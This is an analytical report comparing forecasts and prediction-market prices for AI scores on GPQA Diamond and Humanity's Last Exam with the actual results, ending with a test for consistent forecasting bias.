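After o3, the median forecast for 2026 rose by more than four points to 98.2%, which was too high. By October, the best score was Gemini 4 Argon's 96.4%. The 1.8-point gap is fewer than four of the set's 198 questions, but it is large relative to the number of questions the best models still got wrong. GPT-5.2's 92.4% at the end of 2025 meant about fifteen wrong answers. The forecast implied three or four by the end of 2026, a reduction of about three-quarters in a year. Gemini 4 Argon got about seven wrong, a reduction of about half.

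Scores reached 95% about when forecast, then nearly stopped rising. If the score had risen evenly between the October medians, from 93% at the end of 2025 to 98.2% at the end of 2026, it would have crossed 95% around the middle of May. It crossed in February in Vals AI's runs and in August in Epoch AI's. In Vals AI's runs, neither GPT-5.6 Sol, at 95.20%, nor Grok 4.6, at 94.70%, beat the 95.45% that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached in February. Artificial Analysis got 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and 96.1% at a different effort setting. New models had added about one point, or two questions, in eight months.

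A score of 98.2% may be out of reach for honest answers. If four of Diamond's 198 official answers are wrong, a perfect answerer gets 194 right, or 97.98%, and the forecast fails however good the models are. Four bad questions in such a set would not be surprising, even after GPQA's careful checking. A forecast of 98% on a short exam depends as much on the exam's accuracy as on the models' ability, and the Metaculus forecasters do not seem to have allowed much for that. The same problem affects the fourth median in the early set, 97.8%, with an interval reaching 99.4%.

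### The year a model reaches 95%

Manifold traders also bet on when AI would gain the last few points on GPQA, in a market that opened around July 2025. The best known score was then 88.4%. That August, a trader commenting on Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the benchmark saturated by the end of 2026. It did, though his comment was so hedged that it would have been hard to prove wrong.

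On 25 March 2026, traders in Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025) gave 2026 a 67% chance, with 10% for 2027, 15% for 2028, 6% for 2029, and just under 1% for 2025, which was already over. The favourite, 2026, was correct if the test is GPQA Diamond. By then, however, Vals AI had already measured Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, and the chance given to 2026 had fallen slightly from 69% on 7 March.

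There were good reasons for the traders' doubt, though they may also have been ignoring Vals AI. Google's own score for the model was 94.3%, about two questions lower than Vals AI's. The market's rules also require 95% on "the standard 448-question GPQA", confirmed by a paper or a public leaderboard, whereas developers usually report scores on Diamond. LLM Stats, a leaderboard named in the rules, describes its GPQA entry as the 448-question set, and its highest score in June 2026 was 94.6%, for Claude Mythos Preview. So a trader could believe in February that models had passed 95% on Diamond and still reasonably decline to pay full price for 2026.

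The price is also weak evidence, since only six people had traded. In less than three weeks, the market's probability for 2028 rose from 9% to 15%, though nothing obvious had happened to make 2028 more likely.

Two earlier contracts by Matthew Barnett, a researcher who often posts about AI forecasts, show how wrong prices can be in a thinly traded market. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy* traded at 85%, and its *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy* at 66%. A model that passes 74% has also passed 70%, so the 70% contract should have been priced at least as high as the other. Only ten people had traded the 70% contract and fifteen the 74% one, and apparently nobody thought the profit from correcting the prices was worth the trouble.

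The 74% contract paid out on 28 August 2025, after GPT-5. The payout does little to support the 85% either. o1 had already scored 78% in September 2024, and traders had been arguing about whether it counted as a "major" release. The rules would also have accepted a model that OpenAI staff called GPT-4.5, and OpenAI had released one in February 2025. Traders were betting on what models would be called and how Barnett would judge those names, so it is hard to tell from the price what they thought a model could do.

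The 95% market has clear rules, but the evidence they require hardly exists. If nobody publishes a score on all 448 questions, and the market's creator doesn't accept a Diamond score instead, the market will expire on 1 January 2030 as "Not Applicable".

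## Forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam in 2025

HLE's makers were the first to forecast its scores. In January 2025, when none of the models they had tested reached 10%, Phan and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy on HLE by the end of 2025". Forecasters on Metaculus and traders on Manifold were soon estimating the year-end score too, and most of their estimates were also around 50% or higher. The best unaided score at the end of the year was 38.3%.

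### The makers' forecast

The makers' sentence contains two hedges, "plausible" and "could". People can call an outcome plausible whether they give it a 15% or a 60% chance, so the makers claimed little more than that a score of 50% was possible. A best score of 12% in December would have made them look foolish without proving them wrong. The news site Quartz kept the word "plausible", in quotation marks, when it covered the launch.

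The makers had a reason to choose 50%. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, led the project. He thought that once models scored over 50%, it would be safe to say AI had matched humans on such questions, according to McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*. He and his co-authors added in the preprint that a high score alone would not suggest that a model could do research independently.

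"Humanity's Last Exam" based its forecast on how quickly models had gone from "near-zero to near-perfect performance" on earlier benchmarks. It cited the GPQA paper and a report on the ARC Prize, a competition built around visual puzzles. GPQA fits this pattern poorly, since GPT-4 already scored 39% on it when the benchmark was released. Hendrycks gave a better example, MATH, in Scale AI's launch announcement. When he released MATH in 2021, the best model scored under 10%, and few people predicted that models would pass 90% three years later. But he also said, "We can't predict how quickly the models will advance."

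Progress on MATH supports two quite different forecasts for HLE. MATH scores rose 80 points in three years, or a little over two points a month. At that pace, HLE scores would have risen from 9% in January 2025 to about 33% by the end of the year. But MATH scores rose fastest at the start. By Aschenbrenner's account, the best score went from about 5% to 50% in the first year, and the same gain on HLE would have brought scores close to the makers' figure. The actual result fell between the two forecasts, closer to the lower one.

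*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version published in *Nature*, omits the forecast. The journal received the paper on 7 May 2025, accepted it on 25 November and published it on 28 January 2026. The sentences before and after the forecast remain, so the cut was evidently deliberate. The passage also moved from under the heading "Future Model Performance" to one called "Limitations". In the preprint, it ended by suggesting that HLE might be the last academic exam that models need, but in the journal it ends with the hope that HLE will speed the move to more open-ended tests.

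The makers may not have changed their minds. The journal published the paper after the deadline had passed, when a prediction about 2025 would have looked odd. A later revision of the preprint by Phan and colleagues, which has the final 2,500 questions, still includes the prediction. A model probably first passed 50% without tools in June 2026, about five months after the deadline.

### A forecast of saturation

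Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, predicted much faster progress than HLE's makers did. In a note to clients on 10 February 2025, he wrote that HLE "could be saturated within the next 12 months". OpenAI's deep research had just scored 26.6%. According to McKenna, Downing assumed that later models would improve about as fast as weaker ones had on earlier academic benchmarks.

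Twelve months later, the best score was about 55% with tools and 48.4% without. If experts dispute 15% of the official answers, as HLE's makers estimate, the ceiling is around 85%, so the 55% score was still 30 points short. The top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was still 54.8% in late November 2026, so the forecast date was at least nine months too early.

Downing said only that this "could" happen, so his forecast, like the makers', would not be strictly wrong if it didn't. Still, the steep rise from 9% to 26.6% was a poor guide to the rest of the year, because part of it came from web search, which a model can gain only once.

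### The Metaculus question

Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025) opened on 18 March 2025, and forecasters could revise their answers until 31 December. Metaculus set a "spot scoring time" of 22 March, and a forecaster's spot score depends only on their forecast at that moment. Waiting for the answer, as people could on the 2024 question about GPQA, therefore gives no advantage.

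The copies of the question have no reliable dates, but they can be roughly ordered by number of forecasters, which normally grows over time. The median was 64.6% in the first copy, with 14 forecasters, and 55.4% in a copy with 24. The other two medians come from Metaculus sidebars listing related questions. One appears beside *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (Metaculus, 2022) and must date from after 29 June 2025, when that question closed. The other, with 60 forecasters, appears beside a much older question (Metaculus, 2018).

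None of the copies shows how Metaculus resolved the question. The word "full" rules out scores on the text-only subset, but "an AI" could include a system that searches the web. The table therefore gives the signed error against two scores: Gemini 3 Pro's unaided 38.3%, which Good Judgment Open quotes from the Center for AI Safety's dashboard as the starting score, and OpenAI's 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro with tools.

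| Forecasters | Median | Middle-half interval | Error against 38.3% | Error against 50.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 64.6% | 50.6–75.1% | +26.3 | +14.6 |
| 24 | 55.4% | Not shown | +17.1 | +5.4 |
| 54 | 51.9% | 40.1–62.5% | +13.6 | +1.9 |
| 60 | 50.1% | 39–61.1% | +11.8 | +0.1 |

The unaided score is below all three intervals, but it misses the last one by only 0.7 points, or about 18 questions, which is less than the margin of error of a single run. The three misses should not count as separate failures, since the forecasts were for the same question and probably came from many of the same people.

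If results with tools count, the later forecasts look very accurate. One median was 50.1% and the result was 50.0%, which would make it one of the most accurate forecasts on record for either benchmark. If tools don't count, the same median is nearly 12 points too high. If Zoom's 53.0% for its combined system counts, the errors in the last column all drop by three points, and the later medians are slightly too low.

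The first median, 64.6%, is harder to defend. The best score with tools in mid-March 2025 was 26.6%, so the forecast required a gain of 38 points in nine and a half months. It was more than 11 points above even Zoom's result. The first 14 forecasters may have been unusually optimistic, or they may have been extrapolating from deep research's jump, as Downing invited people to do in a note. Later forecasters and revisions brought the median down by about 14 points, most of the way to the score with tools and about halfway to the score without them.

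The interval in the copy with 60 forecasters is 22 points wide, which suggests that most of those forecasts were made before the autumn, because by mid-December anyone following the news would have known the scores of both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. These forecasts are therefore a fairer test of foresight than the final median on the 2024 GPQA question.

### Manifold's threshold market

Traders in the Manifold market *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025* bet on whether the best score would pass each of five thresholds. Any AI model's score on the full exam, images included, counted if Scale AI's leaderboard or "other credible sources" reported it by 31 December.

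| Best score above | Price in May 2025 | Price in December 2025 | Result at 38.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | No longer listed | Yes |
| 25% | 93% | No longer listed | Yes |
| 50% | 55% | 11% | No |
| 75% | 18% | 5% | No |
| 90% | 6% | 1.4% | No |

In May, four of the five prices implied that the correct outcome was more likely than not. The exception was the contract for a score above 50%, priced at 55%, which was too close to even odds to be a serious mistake. GPT-5.2 Pro's 50.0% would not have changed the result, because the score had to be above 50%. Zoom's 53.0% might have changed it, if the judge had accepted a leaderboard run by the company being scored as a credible source.

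If the probability is spread evenly between thresholds, the May prices also imply a median of about 53%, with the middle half of the distribution running from about 37% to 70%. The actual result, 38.3%, was about 15 points below the median and just inside that range. The site's own expected score, which is an average, was almost the same as the median at 53.8%. By December it had become −16%, an impossible score, presumably because the calculation broke once the lower contracts had paid out.

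Over those seven months, the price of the 50% contract fell from 55% to 11%, and the number of traders on Manifold roughly doubled, from 55 to 108. Traders updated sensibly as the deadline approached, though by then much of the answer was known. The 5% chance they still gave to a score above 75% is harder to take seriously, because no system was within 20 points of that with weeks to go. But a trader who bet against it would have earned only about five play-money cents on the dollar.

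### Manifold's score-band market

In Manifold's market *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, traders bet on ten-point score bands. The rules named Scale AI's leaderboard as the source for the result if it was still up to date at the end of the year, and otherwise a consensus of reliable sources or of Manifold's moderators. A score exactly on a boundary would count toward the higher band.

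The table combines the lowest two bands into one and the highest two into another. Its last column lists the scores that could have put the result in each band, depending on how a judge read the rules.

| Best score | May 2025 | August 2025 | Score that would land here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5% | 2% | None |
| 20–30% | 15% | 6% | GPT-5, 25.3%, if the board had not changed since August |
| 30–40% | 22% | 13% | Gemini 3 Pro, 38.3%, makers' run without tools |
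| 40–50% | 20% | 22% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 41.0%, Google's figure without tools |
| 50–60% | 13% | 22% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 50.0%, or Zoom, 53.0%, both with tools |
| 60–70% | 9% | 16% | None |
| 70–80% | 6% | 10% | None |
| 80–100% | 9% | 9% | None |

The rules don't clearly determine which of four possible bands won, but the case for the 30–40% band is strongest. Scale AI's leaderboard covers models working without tools, and if it was out of date, the obvious substitute was the dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, which helped make the exam.

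In May, Manifold prices implied a median of about 44% and a middle 50% interval of about 32% to 59%. The median was 5.5 points too high, but the result was inside the interval, and this was the most accurate of the dated forecasts for the unaided score. By August, the median had risen to about 53%, which was 15 points too high, and the result was below the new interval of about 42% to 66%. Over those three months, traders had cut the chance of the 30–40% band, which contained the result, from 22% to 13%.

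Measured against GPT-5.2 Pro's 50.0%, the traders' August forecast was more accurate than their May forecast, the reverse of the earlier comparison. May's median was about six points too low, and August's was about three points too high. Both months' intervals include 50.0%.

The two markets also disagreed in May, when traders put the chance of a score above 50% at 55% in one and 37% in the other. The rules can explain part of the gap. The threshold market accepted other credible sources even when Scale AI's board was current, which left more room for scores with tools. A score of exactly 50% would count as reaching the upper half only in the band market, which works slightly the other way. But 18 points is a lot for such small differences, and anyone who thought the rules were equivalent could have bet against 50% in one market and for it in the other. The markets had 55 and 66 traders,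 many more than the GPQA ones, but apparently still too few to keep their prices consistent.

### What changed over the summer

Grok 4 most likely caused the rise between May and August. On 9 July 2025, xAI announced that Grok 4 Heavy had scored 44.4% with tools, almost 18 points above the previous best of 26.6%. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, but its score of 25.3% without tools gave traders no reason to bet more on the bands above 50%. The Manifold prices are only snapshots from before and after the rise, so other news may have contributed.

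Traders clearly disagreed about whether Grok 4 Heavy's score of 44.4% counted. If it did, every band below 40% was already impossible in August, yet those bands still had a combined probability of 21%. Some of that may be neglect, but a trader who was sure the score counted could have made an easy profit by selling them. The price suggests that at least some traders expected a judge to use unaided scores, which were then barely above 25%.

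Forecasters who expected the judge to count only scores achieved without tools had much less reason to raise their forecasts. To exceed 50% without tools, a model had to beat GPT-5's score by about 25 points in under five months, and the best score rose by only 13. With tools, the best score had to rise only about six points from Grok 4 Heavy's, and it did, reaching 50.0% with GPT-5.2 Pro. Metaculus' median forecast of 51.9%, made some time after June, would also have been sensible for a score with tools but very bold for one without.

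Unaided scores had not risen smoothly before the summer either. In tests by HLE's makers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%, but Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, also released after HLE came out, scored 7.8%, no better than the older o1.

### Why traders aimed high, and who disagreed

In the comments on the band market, one trader asked whether models with tools or web search were eligible, and another answered that with any tools, it "still remains AI". A third asked where that would stop, since a model might also chat with human experts, and suggested that live web access was somewhere along the way to that. Meanwhile, the market's creator, who held a growing position in it, rewrote the rules so that the result would not depend on his judgement. By deferring to Scale AI's leaderboard, he had more or less excluded tools, because, as Zoom points out, that leaderboard concentrates on models working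 without them. It isn't clear that the traders noticed this.

The traders worried more about cheating. One asked whether a score of 90% would count if the model had memorised the public questions. Another joked about building such a model by the end of the year. They discussed whether Scale AI would exclude such a model from its leaderboard or list it with a disapproving footnote, and one concluded that the risk was already "kinda priced in".

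Fear of cheating probably explains why traders gave a 9% chance to scores of 80% or more in both May and August. Perhaps 15% of the official answers are in dispute, so a score above 85% without cheating was very unlikely at any date. But this fear explains only a small part of the error. Removing the 80–100% bands and rescaling the rest lowers the median from about 53% to 51% for August and from about 44% to 41% for May. Counting scores achieved with tools matters far more, reducing August's error from 15 points to three.

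Traders also compared HLE with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which AI had recently done surprisingly well. One trader doubted that HLE was harder. The comparison is reasonable for the 41% of HLE that is mathematics, but less useful for the rest, which includes questions about Palmyrene inscriptions and the tendons of hummingbirds. Similarly, the market's creator said that o3 might not do much better than GPT-4o if the exam mainly tested knowledge, though he thought it probably would do much better. On GPQA, too, longer thinking had helped much more in physics than in biology.

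Some traders thought the market's forecasts were too high. When the average forecast was 53.6%, one called it "quite high", particularly since scaling laws seemed to be "coming home to roost". Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers add computing power and data, and the trader evidently expected the gains to shrink. The trader was right that the forecast was too high, as it was 15.3 points above the best unaided score and 3.6 points above GPT-5.2 Pro's score with tools. The trader's reason holds up less well, because the best unaided score more than quadrupled in 2025, from about 8% to 38.3%.

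Another trader called any score above 30% "scary territory" and said it would make him seriously reconsider his beliefs about artificial general intelligence. Models passed 30% without tools in November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 38.3%. That was still about 15 points below the year-end median that the band market's prices had implied in August.

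## Forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam in 2026 and after

Forecasts for HLE after 2025 have deadlines in June and December 2026, in spring 2027 and, in two Manifold markets that opened in 2025, as late as the end of 2034. Most of the forecasts are not yet due. For now, they can be compared with the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard on 24 November 2026, which was 54.8% without tools. The best score with tools by late July was 64.7%, which Anthropic announced for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The two models Anthropic released on 9 June both scored 64.5%, according to AI Stats.

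### The top score on 18 December 2026

Good Judgment Open launched its question on 6 February 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro led the Center for AI Safety's dashboard with 38.3%. Forecasters divide their probability among seven score bands. Staff will suspend the question on 17 December and determine the result the next day.

The site gave each of the seven score bands an equal 14.3% until people began to forecast. Within a day, forecasters had put 34% on a score from 50% to 55%, 45% on 55% to 65%, 21% on 65% to 75%, and nothing on the other four bands. If the probability is spread evenly inside each band, the median forecast was a score of about 59%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from about 54% to 64%.

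Giving no chance to a score below 50% was bold when the leading score was 38.3%, but not foolish. Reaching 50% required a gain of fewer than 12 points, and the best unaided score had risen by about 30 during 2025. Still, a large crowd would normally include a few people who expected progress to stall, so the four zeros suggest that only a handful had forecast by then. The February figures may therefore be a poor guide to what the site's users thought later in the year.

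The bet soon looked safer. Live Science reported a score of 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think as of 12 February, less than two points short of the target with ten months left. That was Google's own figure, though, so it can't settle the question.

A companion question, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), has six answers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, a Chinese organisation or someone else. A tie goes to the organisation whose model reached the score first. On 7 February all six answers were still at their starting value of 16.67%, so there was no forecast to judge.

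### Kalshi's prices in May

Kalshi's contracts depend on the same organisation's scores but run until the end of December. Octagon, a company that publishes commentary on prediction markets, copied these prices on 21 May 2026. Each contract pays a dollar if its prediction comes true.

| Best score at least | Last trade | Offers to buy and sell | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87¢ | 83¢ and 84¢ | $350 |
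| 55% | 63¢ | 62¢ and 63¢ | $8.73 |
| 60% | 56¢ | 55¢ and 56¢ | $17.32 |
| 65% | 39¢ | 39¢ and 40¢ | $7.96 |
| 70% | None | 30¢ and 31¢ | $0 |
| 75% | 21¢ | 19¢ and 20¢ | $166 |
| 80% | 11¢ | 14¢ and 15¢ | $350 |
| 85% | 6¢ | 6¢ and 7¢ | $620 |
| 90% | 7¢ | 6¢ and 7¢ | $751 |

Octagon's summary of the market lists the chance of a score of at least 70% as zero, but gives 39% for the threshold below and 21% for the one above. That is impossible, because a score that reaches the higher threshold also reaches 70%. The zero only means that nobody had yet traded the contract. People were offering to buy it at 30 cents and sell it at 31, which fits the figures for the neighboring thresholds.

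The standing offers are a better guide than the last trades, some of which were out of date. The midpoints between buy and sell offers imply a median forecast of about 62%, with a 50% chance of a score between about 52% and 73%. That median is about three points higher than the Good Judgment Open crowd's in February, although the highest score in tests run by HLE's makers had risen eight points since then, to 46.4%.

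Traders put very little money behind these forecasts. The contracts for 55%, 60% and 65%, which cover the middle of the distribution, had a combined volume of $34. The 85% and 90% contracts had $1,371, about 60% of the total, even though a score of 90% is above the exam's likely ceiling. Some buyers may have been betting on leaked answers, and others may have liked a cheap long shot. The last trade for 90% was also a cent higher than the last for 85%, the same kind of pricing inconsistency as in Barnett's two GPQA contracts.

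Octagon prints its own model's probabilities beside the prices, but these add little information. They are within three percentage points of the last trade for every traded contract, and the model gives the 70% contract the same 23.8% probability as the 75% contract. The accompanying text attributes the high prices to confidence that models will improve on scores of "between 3% and 13%", which were more than a year old by then.

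### Contracts on a single developer

Struct, a site that displays prediction-market trades, lists several from May on whether an OpenAI GPT model would score at least 50% by 30 June. The prices imply a chance of 27% to 31%. OpenAI had by then announced scores of 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 57.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro, both with tools, so the traders must have expected whoever settled the contract not to count those scores.

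A similar set of contracts covered the scores that Anthropic's Claude models would reach on Scale AI's leaderboard by 30 June. In early June, according to Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%*, traders saw a 23% chance of a score of at least 45% and a 4% chance of at least 55%. The 45% contract had drawn $136,000, thousands of times as much as Kalshi's contracts near the middle of the range, so its price deserves more weight.

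The estimate may still have been too low. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June and scored 53% in an independent test, which would have been enough if Scale AI had listed a similar score within three weeks. The traders were right about the 55% threshold, since the leaderboard's best score was still below it in November.

At the other extreme, a contract on whether a Kimi model, from Moonshot AI, will reach 55% in 2026 stood at 37 cents in July, with no trades in the previous day. Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, a page that assesses such contracts, warns that the price is unreliable because there was less than $1,000 in the market. The price looks high, since Kimi K2.5 had scored 30.1% without tools in January, and in May Kalshi's traders gave only about a 62% chance that any developer's model would reach 55%.

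### "One year away"

In late March 2026, several news sites reported that AI was about a year from beating Humanity's Last Exam. The story began on Mail Online, the Daily Mail's website. Briefly's *AI is just one year away from beating 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reproduces the original headline and three quotations, and other outlets retold the rest.

Accounts differ on who made the forecast and how firmly. Donaldson (2026), in *Artificial intelligence ready to score full marks*, attributes it to researchers at Scale AI, who reportedly said that AI could reach full marks in about twelve months. Azernews reports that Calvin Zhang, whom Donaldson describes as Scale's research lead, suggested that some models could reach 100% "within months or a year". Particle's *Rapid AI Gains Put 'Humanity's Last Exam' Within Reach* more cautiously says that top models "could approach full marks" in that time,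 and that the developers present this as "a goal rather than a guarantee".

Zhang speaks as one of the exam's makers ("we wanted to create this"), so the attribution to an organiser is sound. But the forecast appears only in paraphrase. In his two direct quotations, Zhang describes the aim of the exam and praises the "insane progress" of language models, but he doesn't give a date.

The quotation that sounds most like a forecast came from Kate Olszewska, a product manager at Google DeepMind, rather than from an organiser. She told the Daily Mail that "we could get to it pretty quickly" if people there cared about nothing else. Her words appear in Briefly without her name, between the headline and a remark about what the developers believe, so a reader could easily mistake them for an organiser's.

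In all these versions, "beating" the exam means getting full or nearly full marks rather than outscoring people, which would be a vaguer target. Live Science puts human experts at about 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of around 85%.

To get full marks, a model would have to give the official answer even where it is wrong. Zhang may have meant something looser, such as saturation. According to Azernews, he added that examiners would then need questions to which even human experts have no ready answer. On that reading, his forecast comes true if a model reaches the ceiling by about the end of March 2027.

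Progress would have to speed up sharply to meet this forecast. Particle reports that Google's Gemini rose from 18.8% to 45.9%, and a second gain of the same size would bring it only to 73%. In tests run by HLE's makers, the best score rose from 46.4% in February 2026 to 54.8% in late November, less than a point a month. It would have to gain another 30 points in four months to reach 85% by the deadline. Downing's forecast of saturation within a year, which Fortune reported in February 2025, ran out only weeks before the Mail's article appeared.

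Donaldson balances the forecast with "more measured" remarks by Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University who wrote 73 of the exam's questions. Nguyen's remarks come from a university article, Texas A&M (2026), published on 25 February, more than a month earlier, so he was not replying to the forecast. Donaldson quotes him calling the exam one of the clearest measures of the gap between AI and human intelligence, but leaves out the words "For now" at the start of the sentence. These remarks are not evidence that organisers and contributors disagree about the date.

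### The year of 85% and of 95%

Traders in two older Manifold markets, *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* and *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score*, bet on when models will score near the top of the exam. In both markets, they choose among deadlines and only the earliest one that comes true pays out, so the prices amount to a probability for each period.

| Period | 85%, 11 April 2025 | 85%, five days later | 95%, 6 July 2025 |
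|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 18% | 26% | 3% |
| 2026 | 30% | 27% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 17% | 15% | 20% |
| 2029 | 9% | 8% | 23% |
| 2030–2034 | 8% | 8% | 28% |

In April 2025, traders' median date for a score of 85% on Humanity's Last Exam was around the start of 2027. In July, their median date for 95% was about the start of 2029. They therefore expected the improvement from 85% to 95% to take roughly two years, although the highest achievable score may be below 85%.

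The forecasts for 2025 were much too high. The best score in April 2025 was deep research's 26.6%, so reaching 85% by December meant gaining 58 points in under nine months. Traders in Manifold's threshold market were more sensible. Their May prices for scores above 75% and above 90% imply about a 10% chance of reaching 85%, while the market on years gave 18% and then 26%. That rise happened within five days, as the listed number of traders went from 11 to 12, so one person may have caused it.

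The 95% market had five traders. All its deadlines fall by 1 January 2035, it has no option for "later" or "never", and its prices have to add up to 100%. Someone who thinks errors in the official answers put 95% out of reach therefore cannot bet on that, except by guessing the year in which someone will reach it by cheating. Some of the 28% on the last period may reflect that doubt.

The rules for both markets could also cause disputes. They describe HLE as having 3,000 questions, which was true only of the launch version. They also forbid "external assistance", which may or may not include a search engine. Neither point matters while scores on the ordinary exam stay below 85% with or without tools. HLE-Diamond is more likely to cause a dispute, because Claude Fable 5.2 has already scored above 80% on it.

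### Settled, nearly settled and open

The table sorts the forecasts by how much remains undecided at the start of December 2026. Manifold also has a yes-or-no market on whether AI will reach 85% before 1 January 2027, which comes due at the same time as the 2026 row.

| Forecast | Chance given | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled** | | |
| 85% before 2026 | 18%, then 26% | Did not happen |
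| 95% before 2026 | 3% | Did not happen |
| Claude at 55% on Scale AI's board by 30 June 2026 | 4% | Did not happen |
| **Nearly settled** | | |
| At least 50% in 2026, Kalshi | 87% | Scale AI's board is already above it, but the Center for AI Safety's site decides |
| 85% during 2026, Manifold | 30%, then 27% | Best score is 30 points short without tools, and was 20 short with them in July |
| **Open** | | |
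| 50–55% on 18 December, Good Judgment Open | 34% | Contains the leader on Scale AI's board |
| 55–65% on 18 December, Good Judgment Open | 45% | Begins 0.2 points above that leader |
| At least 55% in 2026, Kalshi | 63% | 0.2 points short |
| At least 60% in 2026, Kalshi | 56% | 5.2 points short |
| Kimi at 55% in 2026 | 37% | Due 31 December |
| Full marks in about a year, Scale AI | None given | Due about March 2027 |
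| 85% or 95% in 2027 or later | See the previous table | Due from 2027 |

A score of 54.8% is about 1,370 right answers out of 2,500, five short of the 55% that separates the two Good Judgment Open bands. That gap is well within the margin of error, so the same model could land in either band on a second attempt. In August Artificial Analysis measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, but on the text-only subset and with an older model answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. If the Center for AI Safety leaves the image questions out of its dashboard, the top score there could be above 55% without any improvement in the models.

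## Testing the record for a consistent bias

People who follow AI often say that forecasters always underestimate the speed of progress, because models keep reaching scores sooner than anyone predicted. If forecasters have no bias, results should land above their median about as often as below it, and their signed errors should average close to zero. Results that keep landing above the middle-half interval would support the claim. If results often missed the interval but did so about equally on both sides, that would only mean the intervals are too narrow, which is overconfidence rather than a bias in one direction.

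### GPQA and HLE in one table

The table has one row for each settled score forecast with at least a rough date. The HLE errors are measured against 38.3%, Gemini 3 Pro's score without tools in the run by HLE's makers. The last column instead measures them against the 50.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Pro with tools. The earliest HLE median comes from Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), when 14 people had answered it.

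| Forecast | When made | Months ahead | Signed error | Result inside middle-half interval? | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA 2024, Manifold price | About August 2024 | 5 | About −14 | No interval | |
| GPQA 2024, Metaculus | Between o1 and o3, autumn 2024 | Under 4 | −7.2 | No, above it | |
| GPQA 2025, Metaculus | Between o1 and o3, autumn 2024 | 12 to 16 | −4.9 | No, above it | |
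| GPQA 2024, Metaculus closing median | 31 December 2024 | 0 | −0.1 | Not shown | |
| HLE 2025, the exam's makers | January 2025 | 11 | +11.7 | No interval | 0.0 |
| HLE 2025, Metaculus, 14 forecasters | Spring 2025 | About 9 | +26.3 | No, below it | +14.6, just below it |
| HLE 2025, Manifold thresholds | May 2025 | 7 | About +15 | Yes | About +3, yes |
| HLE 2025, Manifold bands | May 2025 | 7 | +5.5 | Yes | About −6, yes |
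| HLE 2025, Manifold bands | August 2025 | 4 | About +15 | No, below it | About +3, yes |
| HLE 2025, Metaculus, 54 forecasters | Second half of 2025 | Under 6 | +13.6 | No, below it | +1.9, yes |
| GPQA 2025, Metaculus | October 2025 | 2 | +0.6 | Not shown | |

The forecasts were too low for GPQA and too high for HLE, except that the October forecast for GPQA was slightly too high, and that exception depends on which model's score is used. The table uses the 92.4% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 as the 2025 result, but OpenAI reported 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which would make the October median of 93% slightly too low.

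Forecasts tended to be too low on GPQA and too high on HLE, at least for scores without tools, but the record is too small to establish a bias in either direction. Its eleven rows cover only three results: GPQA in 2024, GPQA in 2025 and HLE in 2025. The earliest median forecasts for these results had errors of about −14, −4.9 and +26.3 points, respectively. The errors average +2.5 points with a standard deviation of 21, so the average is almost meaningless. Counting scores with tools on HLE changes the average to −1.4.

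Seven rows include an interval, and the result fell inside two of them. If HLE scores achieved with tools count, the result fell inside four of the seven, about what good calibration would produce.

### How a false finding of bias can arise

Three results could not settle the matter even if they all agreed. When forecasters have no bias, the chance that n independent results all land on the same side of the median is

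P = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If forecasts have no consistent bias, each result is equally likely to come in above or below its forecast. The chance that all the results miss in the same direction is then 25% for three independent results and just over 6% for five. It takes six to get below 5%. Repeated forecasts of the same result don't count towards the six, because an unexpectedly good model released in November would make most of the forecasts before it too low.

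Forecasters also influence one another. Metaculus shows the group's median and Manifold shows the price, so later forecasters can start from what others already think. The groups are often small. Two copies of Metaculus's HLE question each list 24 forecasters, but the median is 55.4% in one and 49.3% in the other, so a few people changing their minds can evidently move it by six points. Soon after Metaculus opened a set of questions about 2025 scores, three of the medians, each based on only three or four forecasters, moved by 10 to 13 points in a week.

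A median is nearly worthless as a test of bias if forecasters could still revise it after the news. Cybench is a benchmark of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 82%. An early copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a median of 70.3% from eight forecasters, but the last Metaculus estimate was 82.6%. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the result was 40.7%. An early copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a median of 65.7%, but the last estimate was 42.4%. The last estimates were within 2 points of the result on both benchmarks, while the early medians were 12 points too low on Cybench and 25 points too high on FrontierMath.

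The Harvard students' 2024 series, which included the GPQA question, looks impressive for the same reason. Its closing medians were within 0.1 points of the result on GPQA and within 0.12 points on GAIA. A third question, Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), covered a software test. Its closing median was 30.9% and the result was 29.4%.

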